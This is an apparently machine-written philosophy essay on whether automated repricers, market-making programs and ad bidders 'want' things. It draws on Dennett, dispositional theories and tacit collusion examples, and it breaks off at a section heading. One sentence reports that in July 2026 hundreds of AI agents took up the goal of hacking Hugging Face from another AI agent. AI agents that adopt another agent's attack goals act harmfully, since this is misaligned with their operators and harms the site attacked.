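# Attributing wants to automated economic systems versus to their owners

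## Automated trading, pricing and advertising systems, and what it means to want

Computer programs now do much of the trading, pricing and advertising in modern markets, many times a day or many times a second, without a person choosing each action. People often say that a trading program "wants" profit or that an ad system "wants" clicks. Such statements might be literally true of the program, a convenient way to predict what it will do, or a loose way of talking about the people who own or built it.

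Two shops sell the same running shoe on Amazon, and each uses a repricer, a program that changes the shop's price when a rival's price changes. All day the programs undercut each other by a cent at a time, until the price is close to the lowest that either owner allows. At two in the morning, the first program increases its price to the maximum its owner has set. The second program's only rule is to stay a cent below the cheapest rival, so its price goes up within minutes too. Both owners are asleep, which raises the question of who wanted the higher price.

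The want might belong to the first owner, since she switched the feature on, or to the software company. Repricer, which sells such a program, calls the feature Sleep Mode. It tells sellers that after a price war they can reset to their maximum price overnight, when sales are lowest, in the hope that competitors' repricers will follow. Connolly, who wrote the help page for a similar product, says its purpose is "to encourage competitors who are also using a repricer to raise their prices". *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that where a product had fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and the market price by 11.4 per cent, although the resulting price cycles were still fairly rare.

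The second program is the harder case because the price went up even though its owner asked for the cheapest offer on the page and its designer wrote a rule about undercutting.

### How the three kinds of system work

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Union's securities regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any feature of an order other than where to send it. These features include whether to place the order, when, at what price, in what quantity, and what to do with it afterwards. The trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader approves every order before it goes out.

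A market maker, for example, offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learns to do this. At fixed intervals, the program reads the state of the market, cancels old orders, places new ones up to a size limit, and receives a number called the reward, which is the cash that flows in or out as other traders fill its orders. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to increase the total reward it can expect.

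Someone has to choose the reward for a trading program. A market-making firm does not want to be holding many shares when the price drops, and a reward based only on cash may not reflect that concern. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore defines a reward that combines trading returns with a penalty for holding inventory, and the penalty accounts for how the balance between cash and stock shifts during the session. Such a formula is an objective function, the quantity that someone builds or trains a system to raise. The firm's own engineers may write the formula and the program, or the firm may buy both from an outside supplier. The program itself determines the individual prices, quantities and cancellations.

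Pricing algorithms vary more in how much is left for the program to determine. The simplest is a fixed rule. In Walmart's *Repricing during item setup*, a guide for sellers on its marketplace, the seller enters a minimum price ($23.99 in the example), a maximum ($49.99) and a strategy, such as staying competitive. The marketplace or a software vendor writes the menu of rules, the seller picks one and owns the resulting offer, and the program only does the arithmetic. The seller presumably wants profit, but a rule like "one cent below the cheapest rival" contains no objective function and no quantity that represents profit. Such tools are common. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, cites 2018 data from a Dutch online marketplace where more than 80 per cent of products with at least three sellers had at least one seller using simple repricing software.

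The designer of a learning algorithm for pricing sets profit as the objective function but does not specify the pricing rule. The program tries different prices, records what they earn and shifts towards those that earn more. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two managers who each buy such a program, neither knowing that the other has done so. Neither understands how the program works or can predict which rule it will adopt. Profits dip a little at first, then prices and profits both rise, and the satisfied managers keep the programs running. They wanted more profit, and neither had thought to plan for a rival's response. Harrington's example is hypothetical, and Chen describes deep-learning models designed specifically for pricing as uncommon in commercial practice.

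A third kind of pricing algorithm is a general-purpose language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT. An AI company trains the model, mostly on text unrelated to the shop. The seller, or a vendor working for the seller, then gives it recent prices and sales and an instruction such as "set the price that will earn the most in the long run", and the model returns a price. Because the goal is stated in words instead of a formula, the model has to interpret "the long run" as well as choose a price for the shoe.

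When someone opens a page with ad space, an auction decides whose ad appears. There are far too many of these auctions for anyone to bid by hand, so ad optimizers do the bidding. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes how an advertiser states a goal and some limits, which a bidding program turns into a bid for each auction. Either the advertising platform or a third party may own that program. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that platforms such as Meta and Google have taken over much of what independent bidding firms used to do, so one company can run the auction and also bid in it on the advertiser's behalf.

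The bid itself takes two steps. A prediction model first estimates *v*, what this particular viewing is worth to the advertiser, given the chance that the person will click or buy. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists the signals that can enter the estimate, among them the device, the city, the time of day and the exact words of the search. The program then scales the estimate to fit the advertiser's limits. Aggarwal and colleagues give the formula for an advertiser who seeks the most value net of cost within a fixed budget, in an auction whose rules would otherwise make it best to bid exactly what the viewing is worth:

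*b* = *v* / (1 + α)

The number α measures how tight the budget is. If the budget is ample, α is zero and the program bids the full value. If α is 0.25, a viewing worth one dollar draws a bid of 80 cents. When spending runs ahead of the budget, α goes up and later bids come down. The program calculates a new bid for each auction but changes α less often. According to *PlatformBid* (2026), real platforms typically update such parameters about every 30 minutes. The advertiser supplies a goal and a budget, while the platform supplies nearly everything else, including the list of goals the advertiser can choose from.

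### Purpose, objective function, policy and outcome

Google's help page has a table that matches business goals to campaign goals. It matches "Increase profit" with getting as many conversions as possible at a fixed budget or a fixed return on ad spend. (A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser hopes an ad will produce.) But a campaign can meet its target with sales that lose money once the shop has paid for the goods. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that advertisers settle for this substitute because maximizing value net of cost requires them to put a money value on each click or sale, which many find difficult.

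So the owner's purpose and the objective function can differ, and both differ from the policy and from what finally happens in the market.

| | Market-making program | Second shoe shop's repricer | Ad bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's or customer's purpose | Earn the gap between buying and selling prices without much risk | Sell shoes at a profit | Increase profit |
| Objective function | Trading returns with a penalty for inventory | None | Conversions, within a budget or target return |
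| Policy | A learned rule from market conditions to orders | One cent below the cheapest rival, within limits | Predicted value, scaled to fit the limits |
| Outcome | A gain, or a loss if prices move the wrong way | A higher price overnight | More sales, some perhaps unprofitable |

"The algorithm wants high prices" could refer to any row of this table. For the second shoe shop, a higher price appears only in the last row, and it is there because of what another shop's program did. Once training is over, a firm can also stop calculating rewards from the objective function, and the learned policy will go on placing the same orders. Anyone who infers a system's goal directly from its objective function has to explain why a formula that is no longer running should still define that goal.

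### Wanting, intending and feeling

A want, or goal, is a state of affairs that something acts to bring about. Intent, the term the law uses, is narrower because it is the purpose with which someone does a particular act. A shopkeeper may want high prices all year, but if she raises the price of one shoe only because the wholesaler charged more for it, her intent in that act is to cover the cost.

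A person who wants a sale may be anxious beforehand and pleased afterwards, but one can ask whether a repricer has goals without assuming that it feels anything. Similarly, when people say that a firm wants a bigger share of the market, they do not mean that the firm feels something beyond what its staff feel. ESMA defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". This definition does not require a strategy to have an inner life.

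Three views of what it takes to have a want compete over these systems.

Philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance starts from the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it is rational and has beliefs and desires. If these predictions are reliable, then on this view the thing really has those beliefs and desires.

On the dispositional view, wanting something means being disposed to act in certain ways across many situations, including ones that never arise. So the second shop's repricer wants a high price only if it would also act to get one when the cheapest rival's price stayed low.

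The principal-attribution view assigns the wants to the people the system acts for (its principals) or the people who built it. On this view, the program has at most a derived goal, which it has only because someone gave it that purpose, as a clock is "for" telling time.

### Two sellers and tacit collusion

The three views are easiest to compare using a simple numerical example. Two sellers offer the same product, and each pays 4 per unit for it. If both charge 6, each sells 100 units and earns 200 a period. By assumption, 6 is the competitive price, which is the price they reach when each does the best it can for itself against the other in a single round. If both charge 8, each sells only 60 units but earns 240. A price of 8 is therefore supracompetitive (above the competitive level), and the sellers gain from it at their customers' expense.

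Either seller can do better still, for one period. If it cuts its price to 7 while the other stays at 8, it sells 110 units and earns 330. Then the rival drops to 6, and from that point both earn 200. The cut brings in an extra 90 once and costs 40 in every period that follows, so two periods later the undercutter is still 10 ahead, and after three it is 30 behind. How much this matters depends on the seller's patience. If earnings one period from now are worth a fraction δ of the same earnings today, and the low price lasts indefinitely, then staying at 8 is at least as good as undercutting when

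240 / (1 − δ) ≥ 330 + 200δ / (1 − δ)

which works out as δ ≥ 9/13, or about 0.69.

A seller follows a reward–punishment scheme when it keeps its price high as long as its rival does, and cuts it for a time after the rival undercuts. The threat is believable because 6 is the competitive price, so once one seller charges it, the other can do no better than to match it. When two sellers stay at 8 in this way without agreeing or communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. Chen explains that American courts have long held it to be lawful.

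Harrington argues that collusion is the reward–punishment scheme, not the high price. If a government forbade any price below 8, both sellers would earn 240 without colluding. The same would happen if two owners had each fixed the price at 8 and forgotten about it. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell these cases apart, but could see the difference if one seller cut its price to 7. That seller would earn 330 once and then 200 against a reward–punishment scheme, but 330 every period against a forgotten price.

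Anyone trying to predict the market needs to know whether the programs are actively keeping the price high or have merely settled at a high price. Whoever oversees the programs needs to know too, because the remedy depends on what causes the high price. If the owner's instructions cause it, the owner can change them, but if the cause is a learned policy that nobody wrote, the owner's emails won't reveal it and someone will have to test the program.

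Liability is the most awkward practical question, since collusion law has traditionally depended on an agreement or an intention. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on competition policy, warns that algorithms may produce anticompetitive outcomes without any direct human instruction. It has recommended that authorities also consider whether the firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. ESMA says the investment firm that uses an algorithm is fully responsible for complying with the EU's trading rules, even if another company wrote the algorithm.

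## The intentional stance: a system has goals if assuming them predicts it

The owner of a learned pricing program usually has no written rule that tells her how it will respond when a rival cuts a price. She can try to predict its response by asking what a sensible seller would do if he knew the same recent prices and cared about profit. Dennett holds that if such predictions keep coming true, the program has beliefs and desires, because having them consists only in being predictable in this way.

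"Intentional" here describes any state that is about something, such as a belief about a price or a desire for a sale. It does not mean "on purpose." In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) capitalized the word to distinguish it from the narrower idea of what someone intends to do.

### Three ways to predict a machine

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move in three ways. She can take the physical stance and calculate the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. She can take the design stance, assume that the machine works as designed, and follow the program's instructions. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Or she can take the intentional stance, which ignores the program too. She then assumes that the computer will make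 the best move available, given the position, the rules and the goal of checkmate, and works out what that move is. Dennett thought in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

The design stance and the intentional stance are shortcuts, and each adds a way for predictions to fail. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also if the machine works as designed but the design is poor.

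*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how to predict a system's behavior using the intentional stance. We first decide to treat the system as a rational agent, then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For people, the basic desires are familiar ones such as survival, food and comfort, and anyone who attributes a stranger desire must explain where it came from.

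### The steps applied to two sellers

In the earlier two-seller example, each seller earns 200 a period if both charge 6, and 240 if both charge 8. Suppose one of them leaves its pricing to a learning program. The designer has set total profit as the objective function, with each period's profit counting nine-tenths as much as the previous period's. During training, the program received both sellers' prices and its own earnings after every period. Whenever it cut its price to 7, the rival charged 6 for ten periods and then returned to 8.

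An observer credits the program with believing that a cut earns 330 once and is followed by ten periods at 200, since it could learn both from experience. She does not credit it with any belief about the rival's costs, because it never received any figures for them. Given its purpose, the program ought to want profit over time, with a mild preference for getting it sooner. A cut gains 90 now but loses 40 in each of the next ten periods, a total loss of about 234 after discounting, so she predicts that the program will stay at 8.

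The observer can make other predictions without reading the program's code. If the rival drops to 6, the program will too, because no other price earns more against 6. If the designer had given each period's profit half the weight of the previous period's, the loss would shrink to about 40, and the program would undercut. And if the rival's owner fixes the price at 8 and leaves it there, a program that is still learning should eventually move to 7, where it earns 330 every period.

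The observer may be wrong, perhaps because training ended before the program had tried 7 often enough to estimate what it earns. Dennett notes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise what we think the person knew or wanted, and only later question whether the person is rational. The observer can do the same with the program, but if she has to revise too often, she would do better to read the code.

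Predictions from the intentional stance are also coarse. Dennett concedes that the stance cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases and sales, though an observer using it can be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. Similarly, nobody could predict a market-making program's next quote just from knowing that its reward includes a penalty for inventory, but the program will probably set its prices to sell when it holds too many shares.

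### Why prediction is supposed to be enough

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone could explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he dismissed the question of whether it "really" had them. By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

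Dennett's argument starts from the range of things on which the strategy works at least a little, which includes people, dogs, clams, chess computers and thermostats. He thinks that nobody can separate the things that really have beliefs from those that are merely convenient to treat as if they did, except by decree. Looking inside the machine will not settle the question. A number stored in a pricing program represents the rival's price only because of its role in steering what the program does, and an observer has to understand the program's behaviour before she can see that role. The differences between thermostats and people are enormous, but they are differences of degree, with no point at which real representation suddenly begins.

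This seems to make wants a matter of convenience. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. They don't need to assume that people have beliefs and desires, so from their point of view, it seems, people have none.

Dennett replies with a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have dialled with the other hand, used different words or sent a colleague, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who do not see this have missed something true about the market, namely which differences affect what happens next. The description "he wants to buy 500 shares" groups together all the actions that would have had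 the same effect. Observers choose whether to take the intentional stance, but they do not determine how well it works.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more exact with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, apart from a few strays, sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

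A record of prices can be shortened in the same way. If a program has chosen among 6, 7 and 8 for 1,000 periods, listing its choices takes about 1,585 bits. Suppose it charged 8 unless a rival had just cut its price, and departed from this rule 20 times. Someone who already has the rival's prices can recover the program's choices from the rule and about 220 bits for the exceptions. Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology's elaborate system of patterns, only by selling it to other people.

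### McCarthy's thermostat and Friedman's firm

The computer scientist John McCarthy held a similar view. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is sometimes correct to conservatively ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. His simplest example was a thermostat, which can have only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a programmer's blog series, adds that the thermostat has one goal, that the room should be OK.

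We can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. McCarthy argued that such ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but more useful when we understand the structure poorly. Even the person who wrote a large program often cannot observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it together with its surroundings may be too slow to be useful. Saying "it believes the disk is full" may then be the only practical way to express what one knows about the program.

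Dennett accepted that a thermostat could have beliefs but thought it had very little inside it to support them. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so its states are hardly about heat. A pricing program that takes in two numbers and puts out one is similar, since its numbers are prices only because it is connected to a shop. A language model that also reads supplier emails and customer complaints has more links to the shoe trade. It would be harder to move to another job without changing anything inside it, so on Dennett's account there is more reason to say its states are about shoes.

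Economists had been predicting firms in this way for decades. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman wrote that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of moving balls, although he does not. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they were maximizing expected returns with full knowledge of their costs and demand. Friedman thought economists should judge this assumption by its predictions, not by whether managers really make the calculations. He expected it to predict well because firms that stray far from profitable behaviour tend to lose their resources.

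Dennett agreed in 1971 that economic prediction is intentional, and that it works because people are fairly close to ideal operators in a market. But he and Friedman disagreed about the words "as if". Friedman needed only the prediction, whereas Dennett held that a system really has a want if attributing that want predicts its behavior reliably enough.

The selection argument also applies to software. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may favour agents that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. Shop owners would produce this effect by dropping unprofitable repricers. The surviving programs would look as if they sought profit, and an economist could predict the market by assuming that they did. But each program would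 keep following its old rule even if the market changed and the rule began to lose money. The profit-seeking would therefore belong to the owners and their programs together, rather than to any single program.

### Lecterns, forgotten prices and copying rules

If successful prediction is enough for having goals, it is hard to see what could lack them. Dennett raised this problem himself, using a lectern as his example. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will keep still.

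He answers that nobody has learned anything, because the forecaster already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose a belief and a desire to fit. The equivalent in the two-seller market is a price of 8 that an owner set and forgot. "It wants to keep the price at 8" fits every observation but predicts nothing more than "the price is fixed" does.

A determined forecaster can also protect a bad ascription by inventing further beliefs. Dennett imagines someone insisting that a woman mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so did not think the gun was loaded. He treats the need for more and more such explanations as a sign that the ascription is wrong. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. One could presumably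 still interpret a rock as a profit-maximizer, but only with a program that supplied the whole pattern itself.

Short pricing rules are a harder case because they do respond to the market. Suppose that the second seller's program charges whatever its rival charged last period. It charges 8 while the rival does, and if the rival cuts its price to 7, the program follows. An onlooker could easily conclude that the program wants to keep prices up and is punishing the cut. Then the rival clears old stock at 3, which is below the cost of 4. A seller that wanted profit would let those sales go, but the program also charges 3 and loses 1 on every unit. The onlooker could instead say that the program wants to match its rival. This is always correct, but only because it restates the rule as a want.

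Dennett illustrates the difference with a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar for food. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a rule about bodily movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Assuming that the mouse wants food predicts a fifth step. Dennett is confident that the mouse would take it, whereas the copying program never makes such an adjustment.

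So the objection is right that the design stance is enough to predict copying rules and the shoe repricer that stays a cent below the cheapest offer. It is also enough for some learned programs. With three possible prices and a memory of one period, a learned policy is a table with nine entries, one for each pair of prices the two sellers might have charged last period. There are 19,683 such tables, and anyone who can see which one the program is using can look up its next price without considering profit.

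The table doesn't show how its entries would change. While the program is still learning, a new rival or a higher wholesale price will alter them, and "it will move towards whatever earns more" predicts the direction each time. The same goal fits many tables, just as "he wants to buy 500 shares" fits many different finger movements. If the owner switches learning off, this advantage disappears, and the goal is useful only where the policy is too large or too obscure to read. Policies quickly become that hard to read. With fifteen prices and a memory of two periods, the table has 50,625 entries, and a neural network has no table to read.

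An opaque program that keeps learning in a changing market therefore passes Dennett's test, provided that its behaviour follows profit. The forgotten price and the copying rule fail. The ad bidder falls in between. An engineer at the platform can calculate each bid from the formula, while a competing advertiser, who knows neither the estimated value nor the budget adjustment, can predict the bids better by assuming that the bidder wants as many conversions as its budget allows. Dennett could say that the competitor has found a real pattern that the engineer, like the Martians, does not need.

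The philosopher Christian List sets a stricter test in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025). He holds that we should treat a system as an agent that makes choices only if doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives. Thermostats fail this test, and so does the chess computer that Dennett began with, because a fixed function from positions to moves describes it equally well. List concedes in a footnote that if we can state the function only by saying that it picks the move with the highest value, we are arguably still describing the computer as choosing. The same argument applies to a pricing function that nobody can write down except as "the price that earns the most".

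### When two goals fit equally well

Suppose a pricing program usually charges 8, cuts its price after a rival does, and about once every fifty periods drops to 7 for no visible reason. Jones thinks it wants profit and treats the unexplained cuts as noise. Brown thinks it wants to outsell its rival as long as profit stays above some minimum. He predicts some of the unexplained cuts but also predicts others that never happen. Each bets on the next price and allows for his own error rate.

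In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two such bettors, Jones and Brown, and argues that both can get rich. Jones uses a simple pattern with more noise, while Brown uses a complicated one with less. Over a long run, each may win some of the bets on which they disagree, without either finding a way to improve his theory. Dennett holds that no deeper fact then determines which of them has described the real desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the disagreement, because the interpretations he had in mind make different predictions, sometimes about matters as serious as whether a person will kill herself.

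He did not expect the problem to arise much with people. He borrowed McCarthy's point that the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated decodings are to both make sense. A human life is like a very long message, while a pricing program that puts out one number per period, in a few kinds of situation, produces a short one. The problem is therefore worst for the very systems that a competition authority would be looking at. Watching the program in new situations makes the message longer, but behaviour still cannot determine its goal without some further assumption.

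If a court asks whether a program wanted profit or high prices, then on Dennett's view there may be no answer. Dennett accepted this, but anyone who thinks there must be an answer needs a different account of wanting.

### The stance and present AI systems

For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an agent, but List treats it as evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations using gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A system might therefore be easy to predict from goals it doesn't actually have. List still thinks that many AI systems already justify being called agents. People ask why an autonomous trading system made a trade instead of holding back, and he argues that the best answers often mention what the system represents and what it is aiming at. If a system is so complex that no other kind of explanation is practical, we have the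 same grounds for calling it an agent as we have with people. Economists already treat firms as agents that maximize profit, so on List's account a firm and the program it runs could both qualify.

Levine thinks that calculators and compilers cannot have goals and that the goal is always their operator's, but he finds this reflexive assumption increasingly unhelpful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from another AI agent rather than from a person.

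Levine also describes a trading bot that outperforms human traders, although its creators cannot say what makes it profitable. The intentional stance predicts that such a bot will keep seeking profit, but not how. Dennett acknowledged this limit in 1971, when he compared assuming rationality to taking out a loan that somebody has to repay by showing how the mechanism works. The bot's owner may be happy without that explanation, but a regulator needs it because the profit might come from better forecasts or from tacit collusion, and "it wants profit" fits both.

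Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies that systems built wholly on optimization are agents. The main target is language models trained on human ratings, but the argument would also cover a profit-maximizing pricing program. Sarma argues that a genuine agent treats some acts as forbidden and stops when it is about to commit one. An optimizer weighs everything on a single scale, so it will commit any act if the reward is high enough. Suppose the pricing program's designer subtracts 10 a period whenever its prices look collusive. Charging 8 then brings in 230, which is still enough to make undercutting the worse option, so the program keeps charging 8 despite the penalty. A minimum price does work as an absolute limit, but Sarma counts limits imposed from outside as a way of managing an instrument.

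This argument is about whether a norm can govern a system, which Dennett's test does not require, so someone who accepts the whole argument can still say that the program wants profit. A system that weighs everything on one known scale ought to be unusually easy to predict from its goal. An observer who knew about the penalty of 10 would have predicted that the program would stay at 8, because ten periods at 200 instead of 230 would cost it about 176 after discounting, and a cut would gain at most 100.

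## The dispositional view: wants are patterns of what a system would do

On the dispositional view, a pricing program's wants depend on what it would do, including in situations that never arise, just as salt is soluble even if it never touches water. They don't depend on whether anyone predicts the program's behavior.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 formula for wants and beliefs. Under this formula, a system wants P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P, supposing its beliefs were true. It believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing P and its other beliefs were true.

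The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. Suppose a program's price feed breaks and still shows a rival's price as 8 after the rival has cut it to 6. The program keeps its own price at 8 and loses customers. It may still want profit, because 8 would have been a sensible price if the feed had been right.

Since belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, a single act never reveals a want. A seller who charges 3 for something that costs 4 might want to lose money, or might want profit and believe that a short price war will drive a rival out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that we have to ask whether all of a system's dispositions, taken together, fit something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

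Many philosophers think this circularity is fatal to any account based on behaviour. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser (2020) rejects behaviourism but thinks it can escape the circularity by using a Ramsey sentence, which describes both states at once without calling either a belief or a desire. For a pricing program, the sentence might read "something inside the program changes with the rival's price and combines with something else inside it to produce the most profitable response." This refers to the inner causes of the behaviour without specifying what they are.

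### Wants without an observer

List notes that Dennett's test makes agency seem largely in the eye of the beholder, which many people will find hard to accept. The dispositional view makes agency a fact about the system. In practice the two views usually agree, since both look at how a system would act in various possible circumstances and neither requires a particular inner structure. They can differ when two theories about a system fit everything observers have seen.

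Jones and Brown were in that position when they bet on a program's prices. Jones assumed that the program wanted profit, and Brown assumed that it wanted to outsell its rival while keeping profit above some minimum. Suppose the wholesale price rose from 4 to 6. If both sellers charged 8, each would sell 60 units and earn 120. A seller that cut its price to 7 would sell 110 units but earn only 110, so a program that wanted profit would have no reason to cut, even for one period. A program that wanted to outsell its rival would still cut if its minimum profit were below 110.

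If the wholesale price never reaches 6, neither bettor will find out what the program would have done at that price. On the dispositional view, there is still a fact about what it would have done, and that fact counts against at least one bettor's theory. But if both theories fit the program's behaviour equally well in every possible situation, a dispositionalist has no further fact to look for either.

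Dispositions also have exceptions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) imagines Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a guest because speaking would set off a bomb. Joe's silence is excused, so it does not count against his having the belief. Likewise, a program can want profit even if it misses opportunities while the marketplace is down. Schwitzgebel doubts that any precise rule separates excused failures from unexcused ones, but he suggests asking how widely the pattern breaks down and how much that matters.

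If every failure to pursue profit could be excused, someone could claim that a program that always charges 8 wants profit but is prevented by its code from acting on that want. A profit-seeking program interrupted by a marketplace outage starts pursuing profit again when the marketplace comes back up, whereas the fixed-price program has no such pattern to return to.

### Whether feelings count

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a version of the dispositional view narrow if it leaves out conscious experience. Stalnaker's version is narrow, and it treats inner states as important only because they help explain behaviour. The dispositional view is so popular that the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who opposes it, calls it the standard theory of desire.

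In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Schwitzgebel defends a broad dispositional view that counts feelings and patterns of thought as much as behaviour. If he wants his daughter to do well in school, he will tend to encourage her, feel disappointed when she fails, and reject the idea of her dropping out to work in fashion. He can lack some of these tendencies and still want her to do well, provided he matches the typical pattern closely enough, just as an extravert is someone who roughly matches the pattern for extraversion.

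The broad version better accounts for creatures that cannot act. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have desires about the weather but cannot act on them. By a purely behavioural test, they have no desires, whereas Schwitzgebel can point to their feelings and excuse their inaction.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the narrow version by imagining that advanced aliens contact us. They argue that we could plausibly know the aliens had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Market programs are more like these aliens than like the weather watchers, because the programs act constantly and we have no independent evidence that they feel anything.

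### A repricer, a learning program and a language-model agent

On either version, the shoe shop's repricer does not want a high price, since it would do nothing to raise a low one. Under Stalnaker's formula, it does seem to have the smaller want of being listed a cent below the cheapest rival.

Even that want is very thin. If the rival began to include free delivery, the repricer would keep undercutting the listed price even when customers paid less in total at the rival. Someone could say that the repricer wants to be the cheapest and falsely believes that customers pay only the listed price, but no information it receives could correct that belief. Stalnaker's formula leaves open whether a narrow dispositionalist should accept such minimal wants or require a system to have several ways of getting what it wants.

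A program that is still learning can pursue profit in more ways, since it adjusts to new costs and new rivals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on narrow theories like Stalnaker's, even a simple learner could have beliefs. On the broad version, it has the behaviour of wanting profit and perhaps a little of the thinking, since after a price war it lowers its estimate of what undercutting is worth. But as far as anyone knows, the price war doesn't disappoint it, so it has at most part of the pattern.

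Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is the language agent, a language model inside a larger program that stores observations, plans and goals as text. Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model this goal and a summary of recent events, and the model produced plans. The agent then met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

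Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this behaviour is part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, given what the agent had observed. Without that goal, little would connect the conversations. The agents also consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve attention, and some philosophers think that directing attention is one of the functions of desire.

A shop could run a similar agent with the goal "earn as much as possible this quarter". The agent might ask a supplier for a discount, or learn from complaints that the shoes run small and correct the product page. On the narrow version, this varied behaviour is good evidence that the agent wants profit. On the broad version, the agent fits more of the pattern than the learning program does, though it still has no known feelings. But one successful party is only one instance of the disposition, so whether the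 agent wanted the party also depends on what it would have done if the venue had closed or the guests had refused to come.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* gives a reason to be cautious about a language model's reports of what it wants. The experimenters tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. The quality of the models' work changed when they were told to try hard, when they were given a role to play, and when a task seemed harmful, but not when they had a chance to achieve their preferred outcomes. The result concerns only the preferences that the models reported, and a model may still work hard for a goal that its owner gives it.

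### Having part of a want

A dieter sees a chocolate cake and feels an urge to eat it. She looks away, tells her friends she won't touch it, and perhaps eats it anyway. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that she has part of the pattern for wanting the cake and part of the pattern for not wanting it, rather than two conflicting desires. He thinks that once we know how she would act and feel in each situation, there is no further question about what she really wants.

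Such an in-between case differs from a weak desire. Someone who mildly wants cake will make a small effort to get it in most situations, whereas an in-between want can be strong in some situations and absent in others.

Many market systems seem to be in-between cases even on the narrow version. An ad bidder bids more for likely buyers and less when the budget is tight. But if the shop's checkout page breaks, it does not alert the owner, even though fixing the page would produce more sales than any change in its bids. The bidder has no way to send a message, and Schwitzgebel normally excuses failures caused by physical incapacity, but the bidder would not send one even if it had an email account.

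Whether we should say that the bidder wants sales depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel's example is Ellen, who says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly treats *bolchevista* as masculine when talking about a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we are predicting which side she will take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if we are worried about her making mistakes in conversation. Similarly, a competing advertiser can say that the bidder wants sales, but saying so would mislead an owner who expects it to look after her shop.

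Schwitzgebel thinks his view handles these cases better than theories on which a belief or goal is either stored or not. Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. A defender of stored goals might say that the bidder fully has the goal of making sales but can pursue it only in auctions.

### Goals stored inside the system

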